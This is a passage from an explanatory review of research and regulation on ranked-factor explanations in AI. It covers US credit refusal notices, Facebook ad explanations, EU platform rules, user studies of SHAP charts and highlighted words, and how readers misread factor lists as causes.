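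Very short explanations do poorly in ratings too. In early 2024, Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues asked 280 people to rate credit explanations with one, two or three factors (*An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations*). Participants found about 35% of the one-factor explanations detailed enough, compared with 50% for two factors and 60% for three. Across all the types of explanation tested, those with two factors were the easiest to understand, but ratings of plain factor lists kept improving up to three. In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), people compared two versions of a loan explanation and found the one with an extra factor more useful 69% of the time.

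The preference can reverse in other tasks. *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) describes a study of meeting schedules that measured an explanation's length by the number of people whose preferences it cited. Participants liked explanations citing two people better than those citing three, and favored two more strongly over four.

People may also prefer longer explanations than they can use well. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) describes a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues of explanations that list visual concepts. The largest group of participants wanted fewer than 16 concepts, but accuracy was highest with at most eight. Six factors may suit a loan applicant, but none of these studies gives a number that designers can apply to other tasks.

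### Principal reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the "principal reasons" or tell them that they can ask for these. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". It also forbids lenders to leave out any principal reason. These two statements are compatible only if a refusal rarely has more than four principal reasons, and the interpretation doesn't define how much a factor must contribute to a refusal to count as a principal reason.

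The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender scored, even if their connection to creditworthiness is unclear. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted. For example, a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without mentioning that the residence was too short. An applicant can therefore receive four correct factors without learning how much each one counted or whether its value was too high or too low.

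Lenders may choose the reasons by various methods, and the CFPB gives two examples. One finds the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants. The other uses the average for applicants who only just passed. Suppose that people who just qualified for the bank's loan had an average debt ratio of 37, half a missed payment and eight years in the job. With the original three-factor formula, the two methods give these results:

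| Factor | Refused applicant | Average, all applicants | Points worse | Average, just passed | Points worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 40 | 30 | 5 | 37 | 1.5 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Years in job | 6 | 11 | 2 | 8 | 0.8 |

The first method ranks the debt ratio highest, and the second ranks missed payments highest. If a notice lists only one reason, that reason depends on the method, and the lender may use either. The second comparison seems more useful to the applicant, because it shows how they differed from people who got the loan.

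Applicants may also receive a second list, of the key factors that lowered their credit score. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender that used a score to disclose up to four of these factors, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. Because they explain the score rather than the lender's decision, the lender can't give them in place of the principal reasons.

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, proposes a version of SHAP for machine-learning models, and the bank later applied for a patent on the procedure. The procedure first groups related inputs, such as several measures of credit history, into factors that make sense as reasons. It then compares the applicant with a single approved profile and divides the difference in their scores among the factors by Shapley's rule.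 The factors with the largest contributions are given as the reasons.

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) examined whether this procedure picks the right reasons. They argue that the approved profile should lie close to the pass mark, which the procedure allows. The Wells Fargo researchers' illustration used a profile further above the pass mark, with favourable values at the 75th percentile of each input.

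Factors that act together cause a harder problem. In an example by Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to the applicant's risk, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 points and recent inquiries add 2.5. Shapley's rule splits the 4 points equally, as it did with the bank's penalty for high debt combined with missed payments. At 2 points each, neither factor appears on a notice that lists two reasons, yet correcting either one would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either listed factor would. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, nothing on the notice would prompt the applicant to check it.

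Ranking each factor by what correcting it alone would achieve does not always work. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so both score zero. In the first example, the harm came from the scoring and the cut-off together, because a list of four would have included every factor.

An accurate list of reasons can still be poor advice. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) found that standard methods for choosing the reasons can highlight factors that people cannot change, or that would not get them approved if changed. A list can also mislead when a decision has several independent grounds and only some are shown. In an example from *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), a study of explanations for denied requests, a benefits applicant who is told only one of three disqualifying reasons may fix that problem, reapply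 and be refused again. The study recommends naming every reason or at least stating that there are others.

In late 2026, lenders still have to give the principal reasons when a machine-learning model refuses someone, but they no longer have the circulars that spelled this out. A 2022 CFPB circular made clear that lenders using complex algorithms had the same duty to give accurate reasons as everyone else, and a second circular restated that the reasons must describe the factors actually used (CFPB, 2023). The CFPB withdrew both on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. A final rule in 2026 removed from Regulation B the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its discriminatory effects. As Shanklin and colleagues point out, that rule left the notice requirements in place, and neither the statute's requirements nor the official interpretation's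 text on reasons changed.

### One reason for an ad

Facebook used a much stricter cut-off when it began explaining its ads. Users could click "Why am I seeing this?" and read a short text about how the advertiser had chosen its audience. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018) checked these texts against the actual targeting in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*. They wrote a browser extension that collected ads and their explanations, then bought ads aimed at the people who had installed it. Because they had set the targeting themselves, they knew what a full explanation would contain.

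Apart from basic details such as age and location, Facebook's explanations gave at most one of the attributes the advertiser had selected. When an ad combined several attributes of the same kind, Facebook appeared to show the one that applied to the most people. That attribute narrows down the audience least, so showing it is close to the opposite of what a reader needs. Suppose a platform has 200 million users, of whom 160 million are interested in music and 1 million in diabetes, and an advertiser targets people interested in both. The explanation would mention music but not diabetes. Information theory measures how much an attribute narrows down the audience as log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the share of people who have it, so music gives 0.3 bits and diabetes gives 7.6.

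Explaining the ad by an interest in music is like explaining the Challenger disaster by the oxygen in the atmosphere. The advertiser did require that interest, so the explanation is true, but it leaves out the attribute that made this audience unusual. The rule of showing the most common attribute was also easy to exploit. An advertiser could keep a sensitive attribute out of the explanation by adding a very common one, and would lose few of the intended viewers.

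Facebook has since lengthened its explanations. In July 2019, it announced that the explanations would show more of the interests and categories that had matched a user with an ad. In January 2022, its parent company, Meta, began removing targeting options about sensitive subjects such as health causes, religion and political beliefs. In February 2023, Meta added summaries of the activities, on and off its services, that inform the machine-learning models choosing which ads to show. Even a full list of the advertiser's choices would leave this information out, since the advertiser only defines who may see an ad and Meta's models decide who in that group does. These are the company's own descriptions, and checking whether the new explanations are complete would require controlled ads like those of 2018.

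### The main parameters under EU law

European Union law also requires platforms to disclose the most important factors, but it doesn't set a number. The Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most others since February 2024. Under the Act, platforms must provide meaningful information with each ad about the "main parameters" that determined who sees it. An explanation that gives only the most common attribute would be hard to reconcile with this requirement. For systems that recommend content, platforms must state the main parameters in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance.

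Like the US credit rules, the rule on ads requires a local explanation. The rule on recommendations requires only a global one, so a user can learn from the terms and conditions that a video service gives great weight to viewing history and still not know why a particular video appeared. However, the rule on recommendations does require some account of the factors' relative importance, which a US credit notice can omit.

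An earlier EU regulation, from 2019, on platforms' dealings with businesses comes closest to addressing the problem of many small factors. It requires search engines to describe the main parameters that are most significant "individually or collectively" in determining the ranking, and their relative importance. Under that wording, the bank's twelve small factors could count as significant because they add up to 7.2 points. The European Commission proposed repealing this regulation in November 2025.

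### Choosing factors that people understand

These cut-offs all select factors by importance or by how common they are, but a short list is of little use to someone who doesn't know what the factors mean. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) presents two questionnaires on which people rate how well they understand a factor, one for numerical factors and one for categorical ones. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) uses such ratings to decide which factors a model should use.

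The researchers used two datasets, one for predicting which customers will leave a phone company and one for predicting from medical measurements whether someone smokes. About 30 people rated how well they understood each factor. The researchers shortlisted the eight or nine most informative factors in each dataset, kept the five that people understood best, and trained a model on those alone. For comparison, they trained another model on the five most informative factors. In the medical data, using the ratings meant that age and weight replaced a liver enzyme and serum creatinine, a measure of kidney function.

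The researchers then showed 60 participants explanations from both models side by side and asked which they understood better. The estimated probability of choosing the more understandable factors was 64.5% for the phone data and about 71.5% for the medical data. Another 59 participants rated the explanations separately on a scale from 10 to 50. The differences were 1.03 and 0.08 points, neither statistically significant. The study didn't test whether anyone could answer questions about the models more accurately.

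Choosing understandable factors barely changed accuracy. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to both outcomes, went from 75.35% to 75.25% on the phone data and from 75.40% to 75.54% on the medical data. *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier trial in which the changes ranged from a loss of 1.5 percentage points to a gain of 0.2.

Limiting the model to five factors may make it less accurate. With all 24 medical factors, Rossberg and colleagues got an average balanced accuracy of 83.1%, nearly 8 points more than with either set of five. With all 19 phone factors, they got 73.3%, slightly less than with five. The models' settings differed, so these comparisons are rough, but they suggest that the effect of a short list on accuracy varies a lot between tasks.

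In return, the list of five includes every factor the model used. Leaving obscure factors out of the explanation of a finished model would be easier and would preserve the model's accuracy, but it would hide some of the real reasons. A US lender must include a principal reason in the notice even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

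## How the list is drawn, and how accurately people read it

Most software shows the chosen factors in a chart. The simplest is a bar chart with one bar per factor and the longest bar at the top. Factors that raise the prediction have bars on one side of a centre line, and those that lower it have bars on the other. For the refused loan applicant, with contributions of 5, 3 and 2 points, the chart would have three bars on the same side. A reader could compare their lengths but would not see the applicant's score or the average.

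A waterfall plot adds both. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) describes each bar as starting where the previous one ended, so the bars lead from the average prediction to the prediction for this case. Suppose the bank's average score is 30 and the applicant's is 40. In SHAP's own software, the reader starts at the bottom, where years in job takes the score from 30 to 32. Missed payments then take it to 35. The debt ratio is at the top because it is the most important factor, and it is added last, taking the score to 40.

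A force plot puts the same information into a single horizontal bar. Red sections on the left show factors that raise the prediction, and blue sections on the right show factors that lower it. They meet at the prediction, with the largest contributions closest to that point. The applicant with 20 years in the job, whose contributions were 5, 3 and −3.6, would score 34.4, so the red sections would run from 26.4 to 34.4 and the blue one from 34.4 to 38. The average of 30, where the sum starts, would fall partway through the red section for the debt ratio.

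Some software uses tables or text instead. The Python package ELI5 lists factors from the largest positive contribution down to the largest negative one, so the second most important factor can be on the last line. Programs that explain decisions about text often colour the words, with deeper colours for more important ones. Other programs write sentences, such as "your debt ratio raised your score by 5 points".

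### Three charts compared

Waterfall and force plots are more complicated than bar charts. In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the extra information helps. Their model predicted house prices in Boston from 12 factors, such as the number of rooms and the crime rate. The 267 participants, recruited online, all had at least a bachelor's degree. Each participant saw two of the three kinds of chart, each for a different house, and answered the same nine questions about both.

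Two questions were about rank, such as which factor was most important. Four were about direction, meaning whether factors raised or lowered the price. The other three were about addition, such as the combined effect of two factors.

The researchers analysed the answers with a logistic regression, which gives results as log-odds. A log-odds value x corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). For rank questions about bar charts, the log-odds of a correct answer were 1.94, a probability of about 87%. They were 2.18 lower for direction questions, at −0.24 (44%), and 1.98 lower for addition questions, at −0.04 (49%). The other figures in this table come from the same conversion. They are estimates for a typical participant, averaged over the two orders in which people saw the charts.

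| Questions | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Direction | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| Addition | 49% | 56% | 40% |

The table shows no statistically significant differences between bar charts and waterfall plots, even for addition, which waterfall plots are designed to show. Waterfall plots did slightly better than bar charts on direction and addition when people saw them second, which the researchers attribute to learning. Force plots did worse than bar charts, mainly when people saw them first. People also rated force plots less informative and took longer to answer rank questions with them. The force plot's horizontal layout, which the other charts did not share, may be partly responsible.

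Two unusual questions pull down the averages for direction and addition. One direction question asked what would happen to the predicted price if a certain factor increased. The correct answer was "You cannot tell", but 91% of participants expected the price to rise or fall, so at most 9% were right. If the four direction questions averaged 44%, the other three therefore averaged roughly 56% to 59%. One addition question asked for the smallest set of factors, out of 12, that would take the price above a certain amount. If the researchers had accepted any set that reached the amount, 52% would have been right, about as many as on the other addition questions. People were therefore better at direction and addition than the table suggests, but still much worse at them than at rank. Leaving both questions out didn't substantially change the comparison between charts.

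The questions also differed in how much work they took. Finding the longest bar takes one glance, but one direction question asked which factors would increase the price if the model did not consider them. To answer it, people had to find the factors with negative contributions and reverse the sign, so a score of 44% doesn't mean that most people couldn't tell which side of the line a bar was on.

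The 91% result is more worrying, because it concerns something people want to know and can't learn from SHAP values alone. In the loan formula, six years in the job adds 2 points to the applicant's risk because the average is eleven, yet a seventh year would lower the risk by 0.4 points. In a model built from decision trees, like the one for house prices, a small increase in a factor might not change the prediction. Collaris and colleagues suspect that participants confused the model with the real world by applying common sense, such as the idea that more crime makes houses cheaper.

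A second experiment, with 279 new participants, tested whether better design would help. The new waterfall plot ran from top to bottom, starting at the average, and the new force plot put the factors that raised the price on the right, as in the other charts. Neither redesign helped much. People did slightly worse overall than in the first experiment, mostly on rank questions. The gap between force plots and bar charts looked smaller, but the evidence was weak.

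In the combined data from 546 people, neither self-rated skill with charts nor knowledge of AI made any particular chart work better, though the researchers had expected experienced people to benefit more from the complicated charts. People who said they knew more about AI found the charts more informative but answered slightly fewer questions correctly. Collaris and colleagues tentatively recommend bar charts because they are simpler and worked as well as the others.

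### Signs, colours and numbers

Another comparison found a smaller disadvantage for force plots. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* showed 438 people explanations of seven loan decisions in one of six displays. Participants had to say whether the model would approve the loan, which factor mattered most, and which factors pushed towards yes or no. The factors had the same contributions and order in every display, so the comparison was mainly between ways of drawing them. LIME's display, which combines a bar chart of the factors with the probability of each outcome and a table of the applicant's values, scored highest for comprehension with 41.2 points. It was followed by the waterfall plot with 39.7, the force plot with 38.7 and ELI5's table with 36.3. The model had only five factors, which may have made the force plot easier to read than it was with 12 house-price factors.

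Readers scored only 23.9 and 23.0 with two displays that left them to infer each factor's contribution. One of these displays was a set of graphs showing how the prediction changes with each factor. When the researchers added the size and direction of each factor's effect, which appeared when the user pointed at the graph, comprehension rose by 0.68 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. The questions were about factor contributions, which the original graphs were not designed to show, so the result supports adding the numbers but isn't a reason to avoid such graphs.

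Colour was among the most helpful elements for 186 people and among the least helpful for 31. For the base value, the average from which a waterfall plot starts, the numbers were 16 and 52. This fits the finding that waterfall plots are no easier to use than bar charts, because the base value is a large part of what they add to a bar chart.

Participants found SHAP's colours confusing, since red marks factors that raise the prediction and blue marks those that lower it. In the loan study, red therefore meant that a factor helped the applicant, but for a risk score it would mean that the factor hurt them. Readers can easily lose track of which outcome the model predicts.

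A designer can avoid the problem by always showing contributions in terms of the outcome the user wants. Hadash, Willemsen and colleagues (2022) tested this for loan applications and music recommendations in *Improving understandability of feature contributions in model-agnostic explainable AI tools*, using ratings of understandability rather than test scores. For example, the bank would show the debt ratio as taking 5 points off the applicant's eligibility instead of adding 5 points to the risk. Participants found this positive framing more understandable, even when the prediction itself was negative. The team also tried labels that stated the direction in words, such as "this feature leads to +5% eligibility". With labels, the framing of the contributions no longer made a difference, though positive labels were rated more understandable than negative ones.

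### Highlighted words

When the factors are words in a text, a program can't choose their order or their size on the screen, and both can affect how readers judge them. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 people 150 sentences each from English reviews, with the words shaded in red to show their supposed importance to a model. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, from 1 to 7. The researchers had assigned the shades at random. If people had judged only by the colours, nothing else about a word should have affected its rating.

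Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, but a word's length and meaning also affected them. Ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. The researchers suggest they rose because longer words had a larger coloured area behind them. Words with strong positive or negative meanings also got higher ratings, as if participants were partly rating what would have mattered to them. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why it would be important.

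People also gave a word of the same shade a lower rating when more of the other words in the sentence were darker. If the same holds for the loan list, a contribution of 3 points would seem smaller next to one of 50 than next to one of 5, even with its number or colour unchanged.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment twice, first with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, then with 60 people who saw English reviews and scores from a real explanation method. Word length distorted the ratings in all three studies. A word's position in the sentence affected ratings only in the German study, so that effect may depend on the language or the task. Comparison with other words affected ratings in both English studies but not in the German one.

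In the last study, participants also saw small vertical bars above the words in place of shading. All the bars had the same width and maximum height. With the bars, the effect of word length disappeared, but the effect of comparison with other words remained. The team also tried adjusting the shades to cancel the expected errors. This removed a drift in the ratings over the session, but it replaced the original word-length distortion with a different one of about the same size.

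### Charts or sentences

*The explanation dialogues* (2025) studied what experts want from explanations under the EU's data protection law. Participants called SHAP plots confusing, and one suggested that plain text would probably be easier for an average consumer.

In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) compared charts with text for explaining QCancer, an algorithm that estimates cancer risk. They tested 94 members of the public and 69 medical students on fictional patients. Everyone saw SHAP charts and explanations based on a simpler score, Occlusion-1, shown either as a chart or as a list of sentences. Occlusion-1 is the change in predicted risk if one factor returns to a healthy baseline and the others stay the same. Every explanation showed the six factors with the largest scores.

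Participants rated how well they understood each explanation from 0 to 10. Members of the public gave the sentences an average of 6.55, SHAP charts 5.62, and charts of the simpler score 5.49. They also trusted the sentences more than the SHAP charts. Medical students also rated the sentences above SHAP charts, 6.73 to 6.18, but gave charts of the simpler score 6.81. The sentences differed from SHAP charts in method as well as format, so the fairest test of format compares the sentences with the charts of the same simpler score. Members of the public felt they understood the sentences better than those charts, while the students' ratings did not differ significantly.

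A separate test asked participants which of four descriptions matched the meaning of the percentages in the explanation, so guessing would give 25% correct. For SHAP, about 32% of the public's answers and 24% of the students' were correct. For the simpler score, the figures were 24% and 39%. These figures are converted from odds, and only the students' 39% was reliably better than guessing. Rago and colleagues combined charts and sentences for this test, so it doesn't show whether sentences improved actual understanding. As with the house prices, people could find the most important factor without understanding what its number meant, and 72% of the public and 86% of the students named it correctly at least three times out of four.

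One of the fictional patients shows why readers need to know what the figures mean. Her predicted risk is 31.9%. According to the sentences, difficulty swallowing increased it by 30.8%, her age by 28.7%, indigestion by 22.1%, heavy smoking by 17.7% and loss of appetite by 11.3%, which add up to more than 110 percentage points. Each figure is correct, because the factors reinforce each other and removing any one of them would greatly reduce the risk. But a reader who treats them as shares of the total, which was one of the wrong answers in the test, will find they make no sense. SHAP's contributions do add up, but the meaning of each one is harder to explain in a sentence.

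### Position on the list

Much less is known about whether a factor seems more important simply because it is higher on the list. Testing this would require showing the same factor, with the same contribution, in different positions, and few studies have done anything like this. Comparisons of charts usually keep the order fixed, and the shading experiments changed a word's colour relative to other words, not its position on a list.

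The closest experiment on order is in Munduku and Negre's *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026), where 122 people read recommendations for a film, an exhibition, a cooking workshop and a concert. Each recommendation came with six sentences giving reasons for it, covering things like price, travel and availability, and only the order of the sentences varied. One version began with the kinds of information that the participant had emphasised when writing about four other situations, such as choosing a phone plan. The other versions used a different participant's priorities, the average priorities of all the other participants, or an order chosen by a language model that was given the participant's priorities.

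After the sentences had disappeared, participants answered two questions about each recommendation, one on a single fact and one that required combining at least two pieces of information. The content was exactly the same in every order, but they got 86.5% right with the order based on their own priorities, 66.0% with another person's, 63.9% with the average and 73.0% with the language model's. The order had no detectable effect on whether they accepted the recommendation. Some of these large differences may be due to memory, and the questions were about the events, not about how a model had chosen them.

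Order can also change people's opinions. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI-written summaries influenced ratings more when people read them before other users' reviews than after them. The reviews had the same influence in either position. The first factor on a ranked list might similarly shape how people read the rest, but that experiment compared two different sources, not items on one list.

The order of a ranked list is supposed to show how much each factor counted in the decision, so a bank couldn't simply choose the order that suits each applicant best. If it put missed payments first because an applicant cared most about them, a reader would reasonably conclude that they had counted most. To use such an order, the bank would have to show importance another way, such as with numbers or bar lengths, and make clear that the order means something else.

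## What readers infer that a ranking does not say

Most people can find the top factor on a list, but many also draw conclusions that the list doesn't support. After reading "main factor: debt ratio", the refused loan applicant might conclude that high debts cause people to default, or that a lower debt ratio would have got them the loan. They might also assume that each factor counts separately from the others, or that the debt ratio is the main factor for every applicant.

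The loan formula shows how these conclusions can be wrong. Suppose the bank lends to anyone who scores 34 or less, and this applicant scores 40. Lowering the debt ratio from 40 to the average of 30 would take off 5 points, and the bank would still refuse. Having no missed payments instead of two would take off 6 points and get the loan, even though missed payments are only second on the list. Their contribution is 3 points because the list compares the applicant with the average person, who has missed one payment.

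The effect of one factor can also depend on another. If the bank adds its 4-point penalty for combining high debt with at least two missed payments, going from two missed payments to one takes off 7 points at a debt ratio of 40 but only 3 at a debt ratio of 30. Across applicants, the debt ratio comes last in the bank's global ranking.

The claim that debt causes default is about the world rather than the formula. For example, an applicant who moves a loan into a spouse's name lowers their debt ratio and score, but the household owes as much as before. A ranking supports causal claims about the world only under strict conditions, which readers can't check from what they see on the screen.

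### Confidence about what is missing

In an online study with 200 participants, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. They used four types of explanation: the model's structure, a map showing which inputs lead to which decision, a counterfactual (what would have to be different for the decision to change), and a list of factors ranked by importance. For each type, participants judged one statement that the explanation gave enough information to settle and one that it did not.

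About 68% were right about what the importance list showed. Few recognised that they could not tell from the list whether the other statement was true, and those who got this wrong were more confident than those who got it right. People also read too much into the maps, which they found easy to understand. Xuan and colleagues suggest that an explanation that is easy to understand may convince people that it is true and also lead them to misinterpret it.

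There was only one open statement for each type, so the result depends heavily on its wording. People taking a test may also expect every question to have an answer, which may partly explain why 91% thought they could tell how a change would affect a house price. But this expectation doesn't easily explain participants' confidence, because someone who suspected that the list didn't settle the question but chose an answer anyway should have felt less sure.

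### From a few cases to the whole model

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found similar overconfidence about familiar devices. People think they know how the devices work until they have to explain them, which Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether SHAP explanations of single predictions give people the same illusion about a whole model.

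Participants played private lenders on a fictional lending site, where a model of 100 decision trees predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven factors. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, which showed the factors' contributions in SHAP's usual red and blue, with stronger colours for larger contributions, and left out any below one percentage point. Participants could look up exact figures, sort the table, bring up other requests and try out invented borrowers, so they had far more to learn from than an applicant with a single list.

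Forty people took part in video calls with a researcher, and 107 took part online by themselves. They rated their understanding several times on a scale from 1 to 7. A 4 meant they thought they knew the relative importance of the factors, and a 7 meant they thought they also knew how much each value counted and how the factors might interact. They also answered eight test questions. For six, they chose which of five ranges contained the model's prediction for a borrower, and for two, they picked the riskiest or safest of three borrowers. Guessing would give 1.86 correct answers on average.

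| Average rating of own understanding | With a researcher | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| Before any explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After using the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |
| **Correct answers out of 8** | 2.85 | 2.66 |

People who worked alone felt they understood the model better after using the explanations, and they stayed confident through the test. Their ratings fell only when they saw their results, and ended up lower than before the explanations. Those with a researcher present became less confident earlier, when they had to write down how the model worked. They had also spent an average of 9.8 minutes exploring the table, compared with 3.8 for those who worked alone.

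Some of the gap between ratings and results arises because the test required more knowledge than people claimed to have. Someone who rates their understanding at 4 claims to know which factors matter more, which isn't enough to choose the right range out of five. Both groups beat guessing, but everyone who took the test had seen the explanations, so the study doesn't show how much the explanations helped.

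Six participants thought aloud as they worked, which showed how they generalised from single cases. One soon decided that "credit history correlates with the prediction without dependencies", then looked at more requests and found an exception. Others built rules from a few factors, such as that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, and missed the effect of another factor, such as gender. All six realised that factors interacted, but they often misjudged how much. Some assumed that a factor's effect must go in one direction as its value rises, and called the model illogical when the effect changed direction. An applicant who gets only one list has no other case that could reveal such mistakes.

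### How people pick a cause

Readers easily take the "top factor" to be the cause, but people don't choose causes the way software calculates contributions. They favour unusual causes, like the Challenger's faulty seals, and causes that someone could have controlled. They also consider what could have happened instead.

*Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) describes an experiment by Rachel McCloy and Ruth Byrne that used two versions of a story. In both versions, a runner with a sprained ankle takes painkiller A, which causes fatigue, and loses a race. Participants judged that painkiller A had caused the poor performance when they knew of a painkiller B without side effects, but judged it to be less of a cause when painkiller B would also have caused fatigue.

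A contribution in the loan list doesn't depend on such alternatives. Suppose the applicant could have lowered the debt ratio by spreading an existing loan over more years, which would have reduced the monthly repayments. People would probably blame the choice of a short loan, but they would probably blame it less if only short loans had been available. The debt ratio contributes 5 points either way, because the bank compares it with the average applicant's.

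Contributions don't measure how unusual a value is either. A debt ratio of 34 and six years in the job would each contribute 2 points, so the list would show them as tied. But that debt ratio is one standard deviation from the average, while six years in the job is only half a standard deviation away.

What readers infer also depends on the type of factor. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites earlier research in which people imagining how an accident could have been avoided did not spontaneously change continuous quantities such as time or speed. The debt ratio is also continuous, so an applicant wondering what went wrong may think first of a particular missed payment. If the list then puts the debt ratio first, the applicant may take this as a correction to their view of the cause, although the bank has only calculated a difference from the average.

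### From the model to the world

Jin and colleagues saw people treat factors as causes in interviews for the *EUCA* framework. In 2019, they interviewed 32 adults from the Vancouver area, aged 19 to 73, who had no technical training in AI. Each participant considered situations in which AI might help with a decision, such as selling a house, checking their risk of diabetes, buying a self-driving car or preparing for an exam on birds. Participants first said what they would want the system to explain. The researchers then showed them cards with different kinds of explanation, including ranked factors and similar cases, and asked them to choose, rank and combine the most useful ones.

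In the diabetes task, people used the ranked factors to plan changes to their health. The task encouraged this, because in one storyboard they were asked how to adjust their lifestyle to lower the risk. But the researchers had picked the factors by hand as placeholders, so they did not come from a model. Jin and colleagues list an "illusion of causality" as a drawback of factor lists, along with confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits what one already believes. They recommend factor lists for checking a decision, but for improving an outcome they recommend other forms of explanation, such as graphs of how the prediction changes with one factor.

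The distinction matters in medicine because a measurement can predict a disease without being something to treat. Someone could lower a blood sugar reading by skipping breakfast before the test, which might change the model's prediction but would not change the person's long-term risk.

Interviews can show that people make this mistake, but not how often or whether the explanation causes it. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) ran two studies in which people made decisions alone, with unexplained predictions, or with predictions explained by factors. Laypeople played an abstract investment game in one study, and property experts estimated listing prices for real German apartments in the other. The researchers concluded that AI systems can use factor explanations to reshape how people understand the world. An expert could learn something true about the market from a good model this way, but people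 may also learn a model's mistakes.

Tešić and Hahn measured whether explanations change people's beliefs about causes. They used counterfactual explanations, not ranked lists. In their first experiment, 93 people advised a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. They considered nine factors. Some, like an advanced degree, plausibly raise salaries. Some, like an office plant, seem irrelevant. Others, like renting a penthouse, are more likely to result from a high salary than to cause it.

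One group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000 a year. A third group also got a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had rented a penthouse. Everyone rated, from 0 to 100, whether they expected people with each characteristic to earn more, and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it in the hope of earning more. Only the second question was meant to measure beliefs about causes.

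The third group rated the recommendations higher than either of the other groups did (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). It did not differ significantly from the second group in how well it expected the factors to predict salary, so the explanations seem to have changed beliefs about causes, not just beliefs about what goes with a high salary. The pattern held for most factors, except the degree and the choice between public and private sector, where ratings were already high.

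The second group is the closest to readers of a factor list, because its members knew which factors the system used but saw no counterfactuals. In the first experiment, its recommendations did not differ significantly from those of people who had heard nothing about AI (p = 0.74). In a second experiment, with 271 people, the group's recommendations were higher (p = 0.02). Naming factors may therefore be enough to make them look like causes, but the evidence is mixed. Members of this group were also told that they did not know how important each factor was. A ranked list adds that information, and neither experiment tested the effect of adding it.

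The effect of group in the first experiment was fairly small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in ratings. Most people already have opinions about salary, and Tešić and Hahn expect the effect to be at least as large on less familiar subjects, because the explanations always raised recommendations for factors that people thought were weakly related to salary. But their explanations changed one factor at a time, and they suggest that explanations combining several factors might influence people less.

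### Warnings

The second experiment also tested a remedy. Half the participants saw a note saying that factors can be correlated with a higher salary without causing it. For people who received counterfactual explanations, the note added that those explanations were about correlations too. The note appeared on its own page, and participants saw a reminder before answering.

The warning lowered the recommendations of people who had received explanations (p = 0.01) to the level of those who had seen only the factors and the prediction. It made no significant difference among people without explanations. Naming the factors had itself raised recommendations in this experiment, so even when a warning removes the extra effect of the explanations, people may still believe too strongly that the factors are causes.

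A general warning also can't help readers identify which factors are causes. The same warning applies to an advanced degree, which probably does help some people earn more, and to an office plant, which doesn't. The warning doesn't address the other misreadings either. Someone could accept that a loan model finds only correlations and still believe that the debt ratio is the main factor for every applicant.

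### Counterfactual statements

The bank could correct false hopes about the decision more directly by saying what would have changed it. It could tell the applicant that they would have got the loan with no missed payments instead of two, or with a debt ratio of 28 instead of 40. Both statements are true, and neither follows from the order of the factors. The bank would still have to choose which one to show.

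Warren and colleagues tested such statements with 127 people and a simulated app that judged whether someone had drunk too much to drive. The app used a standard approximate formula with five factors: units of alcohol, body weight, drinking time, gender and whether the person had a full stomach. One group saw counterfactual statements, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of five. Another saw causal statements, for example that John was over the limit because he drank five units. A third saw only a description of the result.

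In the training phase, participants predicted the app's decision for each person, then saw the correct answer with the type of statement assigned to their group. They then predicted decisions for new cases without seeing explanations or correct answers. Those who had seen counterfactual statements predicted better than those who had seen only descriptions, so they learned something from the statements that they did not learn from the correct answers alone. They were also more satisfied with their explanations than people who had seen causal statements, and trusted them more, but they predicted no better.

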